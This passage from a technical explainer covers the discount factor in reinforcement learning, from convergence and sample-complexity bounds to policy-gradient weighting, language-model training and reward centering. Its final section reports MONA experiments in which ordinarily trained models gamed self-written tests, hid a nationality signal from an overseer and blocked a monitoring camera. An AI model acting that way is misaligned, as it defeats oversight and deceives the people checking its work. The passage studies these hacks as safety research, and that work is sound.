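where η is again the step size. As in Q-learning, γ appears once, in front of the estimate for the next state. The program never computes γ^t. A reward t steps away reaches V(x) through t successive estimates, and each one multiplies it by γ.

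A discount factor closer to 1 can slow the correction of errors. Suppose every estimate is too high by 1. At γ = 0.9, the target r + γV(y) is too high by 0.9, so an update with learning rate η = 0.1 removes only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the error. At γ = 0.99 it removes 0.001, so the error shrinks ten times more slowly. In a Q-learning test in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, high values of γ converged slowly and low ones led to worse policies.

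### How much data a long horizon needs

A high γ also makes the return noisier. If each reward has independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the discounted return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1−γ²). This is 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Suppose an action's only effect is one extra unit of reward on the next step. Detecting that effect in the return takes about eight times as many samples at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9, because most of the noise comes from later rewards that the action does not change.

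In 2013 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen proved how fast the need for data grows in general. Their learner can try any action in any state in a simulator and has to estimate the optimal values to within an error ε. For each action in each state, it needs a number of samples proportional to

1/((1−γ)³ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes 1/(1−γ) ten times larger, so the learner needs a thousand times as much data.

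If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so an average over n sampled next states has an error of about 1/((1−γ)√n). These errors can add up over another 1/(1−γ) steps, to a total of 1/((1−γ)²√n). Setting this total equal to ε gives a rough estimate of n = 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). Azar and colleagues removed one power of 1/(1−γ) by showing that the noise cannot be at its largest at every step, since the whole return never varies by more than 1/(1−γ). Gen Li and colleagues later proved that plain Q-learning needs the fourth power in the worst case.

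The thousandfold increase applies when the permitted error stays fixed in units of reward, even though the values become ten times larger. If the learner needs only the same percentage accuracy, the permitted error also grows tenfold, and the learner needs 10 times as much data instead of 1,000 times.

### What a short horizon can cost

A smaller γ saves data but may lead to the wrong policy. Let γ_eval be the discount factor by which we judge a policy, and γ the smaller one that the planner uses. Suppose that no reward is negative and none exceeds Rmax. For any policy, raising the discount factor from γ to γ_eval cannot lower the value, and it raises the value by at most

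Rmax/(1−γ_eval) − Rmax/(1−γ) = Rmax(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ))

The policy that is best under γ_eval loses at most this amount, D, when we value it with γ instead. The planner's policy is at least as good under γ, and its value can't drop when we go back to γ_eval, so under γ_eval it falls short of the best policy by at most D. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) use this bound as the first half of a longer one in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

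In the near-and-far example, a planner with γ = 0.7 values the near option at 3.33 and the far one at 2.29, so it chooses the near one. Judged at γ = 0.99, the near option is worth 100 and the far one 194, a loss of 94. The bound allows a loss of 2 × (100 − 3.33) = 193. At γ = 0.9 the bound still allows 180, but the actual loss is zero, because the planner chooses the far option at every γ above 0.794. The bound holds, but it gives little information about the loss in any particular problem.

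### When a lower γ does better

The bound assumes planning with the true transition probabilities. Jiang and colleagues studied planning with probabilities estimated from data. They generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states and two actions, in which each action could lead to five different states. For each process they produced data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, computed the best policy for that model at eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and scored every policy in the true process at γ_eval = 0.99.

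As the discount factor γ used for planning was raised, the loss first fell and then rose. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, far below the 0.99 used for evaluation.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a method fits random variation in its data. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so errors in the transition probabilities don't affect the planner's choice, and only one policy can be optimal (if no two actions tie). As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some set of transition probabilities, so errors can lead the planner to more wrong policies. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal once γ is close enough to 1.

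If a policy is optimal at one γ for some set of transition probabilities, then at any higher γ it is optimal for some other set. For example, if a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5, the transitions can be slowed so that at each step the state stays the same with probability 8/9 and otherwise follows the original probabilities. A planner with γ = 0.9 then ranks all policies exactly as a planner with γ = 0.5 did before the change, so the same policy is optimal.

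The second half of their bound measures the cost of estimation errors. With n samples of each action in each state, it adds

(2Rmax/(1−γ)²) × √( ln(2SAN/δ) / (2n) )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that can be optimal, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. This term grows with γ, while D shrinks. For ten states, two actions, N = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, the sum is smallest at γ = 0.67 for 1,000 samples and at γ = 0.90 for 10,000. As a guarantee it is almost worthless, since even with 10,000 samples it allows a loss of 95 when no policy can be worth more than 100. The experiments are much better evidence.

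Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when the model was exact but the search was limited. In RockSample, a standard planning problem, their program simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs before each move. For all three numbers of runs, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. They also tried choosing γ from the data alone by planning on two thirds of the samples and testing the policy on a model built from the rest. This method came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. It is biased, though, because a model built from few samples contains too little randomness and can make a short-sighted policy look good.

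*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the set of possibly optimal policies seems to grow gradually with γ, so γ can be used to control the set's size. In *POMRL* (2022), prior knowledge about the transition probabilities raised the best γ, just as more data did.

Short horizons work well in random decision processes because the effect of an action fades quickly. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) bounds the loss from planning with a short horizon, using how strongly actions influence the next state and how much the values of states differ. If actions have no influence on the next state, planning with γ = 0 loses nothing. This is true in the shop with two types of customer, where a coin toss decides who comes next, so a program that can tell the types apart can ignore future rewards. In the near-and-far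 example, the first choice decides everything that follows, so the program has to take later rewards into account.

Lefebvre and Durand also prove that when an agent sees only part of the state, its actions influence what it sees next no more than they influence the underlying states. They take this as a reason to use short horizons in such problems.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (July 2026) reports an exception. It compares a planner that maximises reward with one that also values information, in tasks where the agent can make observations before committing to a choice. In the Tiger task, both succeeded at least 99 percent of the time at every γ from 0.9 to 1. In two tasks that need several observations, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9, making about two observations in one task and six in the other. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner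 succeeded more often, by 22 and 7 percentage points. It also succeeded more often without discounting. An agent that has to collect evidence before acting needs a horizon at least as long as the time it takes to collect that evidence.

### Lower γ as a penalty on large estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found what a lower γ does inside the temporal-difference update. A little algebra turns r + γV(y) − V(x) into

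(γ/γ_eval) × [ (γ_eval/γ) r + γ_eval V(y) − V(x) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ) V(x) ]

The bracket is the update for γ_eval, with larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V(x) towards zero. The factor in front is a smaller step size. Lowering γ is therefore the same as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty on the square of each estimate. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

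In the earlier Q-learning example, the can-collecting robot had a reward of 2, a next estimate of 12 and a current estimate of 10, so the ordinary bracket at γ = 0.9 is 2.8. With γ_eval = 0.99, the second form gives the same value, (1/1.1) × (2.2 + 11.88 − 10 − 1) = 2.8, where the final 1 is the penalty.

The more often a state appears in the data, the more often it receives this pull. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low γ to help most when the data cover all states evenly. They tested this on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids with γ_eval = 0.99 and averaged the results. A lower γ reduced the error considerably when data were scarce. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and also when the process moved slowly between regions, so that a short run showed only some of the states. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates did about as well as a low γ.

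They then trained TD3 on simulated robots for at most 200,000 time steps. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and scored the final policy by its total undiscounted reward over 1,000 new episodes. The best γ was about 0.99 with 200,000 steps. Lower values generally did better with fewer steps, though the results varied widely between robots. This supports raising γ during training, as OpenAI did with its Dota program, since the amount of data grows.

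### An update that follows no objective

Many current programs adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers θ, and the program moves θ in the direction that raises the objective fastest, called the gradient. For the discounted return, the policy gradient theorem gives this direction as

E[ Σ_t γ^t × ψ(x_t, a_t) × Q(x_t, a_t) ]

Here ψ is the change in θ that makes action a_t more likely in state x_t, and Q is the expected discounted return from that point on. The discount factor γ appears both inside Q and in the weight γ^t in front. This weight makes later decisions count for less, since the return is measured from the start.

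Most programs leave out the weight γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 1,000 would have a weight of 0.00004, so the program would learn almost nothing from late steps. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software collection, omit the weight, and only one of the accompanying papers mentions it. The usual update thus discounts the rewards that follow an action but not the states in which the program acts.

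Philip Thomas asked in 2014 whether the usual update is the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas show that in general it isn't, using an episode with at most two decisions. At the first, the agent continues with probability p and otherwise ends the episode. At the second, it receives a reward of 1 with probability q and otherwise receives nothing. A separate adjustable parameter sets each probability. The expected total reward is pq, and the expected discounted return is γpq.

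Let p′ and q′ be the rates at which p and q change with their numbers. The usual update is γp′q for the first number and pq′ for the second. If these were the slopes of a single function, the rate at which the first slope changes with the second number would equal the rate at which the second slope changes with the first number. These rates are γp′q′ and p′q′, which are equal only at γ = 1, so for γ < 1 the update does not follow the slopes of any single function.

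This update still makes the reward more likely. In another of their examples, it leads to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions that it cannot tell apart, so it chooses A with the same probability at both.

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 1 | −1 |
| Second decision | −2, and later 100 | 2, and later −100 |

Always choosing A earns 99 in total, and always choosing B earns −99. A also gives the higher first reward. At γ = 0, the usual update counts only the immediate reward at each of the two decisions. A's reward is 2 higher at the first and B's is 4 higher at the second, so the program learns to choose B. The true discounted gradient would leave out the second decision, and the undiscounted gradient would include the 100, so both would lead to A. Nota and Thomas used γ = 0 for simplicity and note that longer problems can produce the same failure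 at γ = 0.99.

### Defences and repairs

In tasks that never end, the usual update approaches the gradient of the average reward as γ approaches 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* shows that this gradient equals the usual update plus 1−γ times a term that is hard to compute, because it depends on how the policy changes the long-run share of time spent in each state. For episodes that end, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient and proves that its bias is at most proportional to 1−γ.

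Wang, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) that the usual update still reaches the best policy if each state has its own adjustable numbers and every state can be a starting state. The weight on a state then affects only how fast its numbers change, not the direction. In Nota and Thomas's counterexample, both decisions depend on one number, so the weights determine which decision the update favors. Neural networks also share numbers between states, so the guarantee does not cover them.

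The wrong weights can even speed up learning. Wang and colleagues compare the usual update with the exact one at the same step size. They show that, in the long run, the usual update's error divided by the exact update's error equals the average, over states, of each state's discounted share of visits divided by its actual share. Suppose two states have discounted shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and actual shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The average of 1.125 and 0.5 is 0.81, so the usual update ends up with 19 percent less error. If the actual shares were 0.95 and 0.05, the average would be 1.47, and the usual update would end up with 47 percent more error.

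They also trained neural networks on two small grid worlds and on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, with ten random seeds each. At the lower values of γ, the usual update often learned faster than a corrected one. The two updates became more alike as γ approached 1.

Wang and colleagues also review attempts to correct the update. Zhang and co-authors (2022) put γ^t back into PPO, a popular policy gradient algorithm, and found that PPO did better without it on some tasks. They suggested that late steps help the network learn useful features. Che and co-authors (2023) trained a second network to estimate the right weight for each state, which is less noisy than using γ^t itself. Tosatto and co-authors (2022) avoided the weights by learning the gradient of Q through its own Bellman equation. Each method has some drawback, and the usual update remains standard. In an October 2026 revision, Nota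 and Thomas still call the reason for its practical success an open question.

### Training language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a training program can treat each token as an action. In reasoning tasks, the reward usually comes once, after the last token, when a checker marks the answer right or wrong. Every answer ends, so the total reward is finite without discounting.

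DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned this way. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and applies the resulting score to every token of that answer. The formula has no discount factor, which amounts to γ = 1. In TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, the default γ for PPO is also 1.

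The usual reasons for a lower γ are weak here because the only reward comes at the end. Discounting reduces noise by giving less weight to later rewards that an action does not affect. With a single final reward, there are no such rewards to filter out, and γ only shrinks the signal and the noise together. At γ = 0.99, a token 1,000 places before the end would receive about 0.00004 of the reward.

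A γ below 1 also favours short answers. At γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.82 at the first token if the answer takes 2,000 tokens, but 0.37 if it takes 10,000. A designer who wants only correctness has no reason to reward brevity. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses discounting to encourage shorter answers.

Discounting is more useful in agent tasks, where a model takes many turns and uses tools. In 2025, Lang Feng and colleagues proposed a variant of GRPO that scores each turn by its discounted return, measuring delay in turns rather than tokens. If two attempts reach the same situation and one finishes the task sooner, the faster attempt's action in that situation gets the higher score. At γ = 0.95, a success five turns away counts for 0.77 of its full value, and one ten turns away counts for 0.60.

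Proofs that rely on the contraction do not apply when γ = 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a policy gradient theorem for this case. The theorem covers policies that give every action a positive probability, as a language model's softmax output does. It weights states by a visit count that stays finite without discounting.

### Learning without the large constant

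When γ is near 1, most of every state's value is the average reward divided by 1−γ. For the can-collecting robot at γ = 0.99, a program has to learn a number around 166 before it can detect the difference of 1.7 between the two states' values, which determines the robot's actions.

Abhishek Naik and colleagues proposed reward centering in 2024 to remove this constant. The program keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward before the update. In an endless task, subtracting a constant c lowers every value by c/(1−γ) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Subtracting the robot's average of 5/3 leaves values close to its biases, 0.28 and −1.39. Naik and colleagues found that centering substantially improved discounted learning methods, with larger gains the closer γ was to 1. Adding a constant to all rewards made the standard methods much worse but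 did not affect the centered ones. In tasks that end, the same subtraction would change the goal, because longer episodes would have more subtracted from their return.

With centred rewards, a program can also drop γ altogether. Average-reward Q-learning changes Q(x, a) to

Q(x, a) + η × [ r − g + max over b of Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) ]

where g is the current estimate of the average reward. For the robot searching on a high battery, the correct values make the bracket 0.33 if the battery stays high and −1.33 if it runs low. These outcomes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the changes cancel on average and the estimate stays where it is.

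Without γ, the update is no longer a contraction, so the guarantees that depend on contraction are lost. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, the designer also has to know or assume whether the process always settles into a single group of states. If it can settle into several, the average may depend on the starting state, and a single number g is not enough.

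Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, aim for the average reward but keep γ in the algorithm and change it on a schedule. They multiply each reward by 1−γ so the values approach the average reward instead of growing without limit. Their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε³ to estimate the best average reward within ε, compared with 1/ε⁵ in the earlier analysis of a similar method. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as much data instead of 32. A more complicated method from 2025 achieves 1/ε², which matches the known lower limit in its dependence on ε.

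### A short horizon as a safeguard

Designers can also choose a short horizon to limit what a program learns to do. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one such method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It addresses reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Some hacks take several steps, each of which may look harmless to a human overseer.

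In MONA, each action receives its immediate reward plus a score for how promising the overseer thinks it is. Later rewards do not affect the update for earlier actions, so the program learns as if γ were 0, and any foresight comes from the overseer. In the near-and-far example, a program with γ = 0 would normally take the near option, but it takes the far one if the overseer understands the problem and scores that option higher. The program can't learn to prefer a plan just because the plan led to high rewards later.

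Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Tests and code.** A language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the overseer's opinion of the tests took the place of the later reward, and the model did not learn this trick.
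- **Loan applications.** A model writes an assessment of an applicant and then makes a decision based on it. The rewards favoured decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality, while the overseer penalised any open mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the information in its text, and MONA did not.
- **Boxes and a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera stops the task once it sees that happen. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in more. The MONA agent delivered one box.

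In all three experiments, MONA prevented the hack without detecting it and without any information that ordinary training lacked. Its weakness is that the program can plan only as far ahead as its overseer can. A good plan gets a low score if its early steps look pointless to the overseer, and the program will not discover that plan by trial and error.
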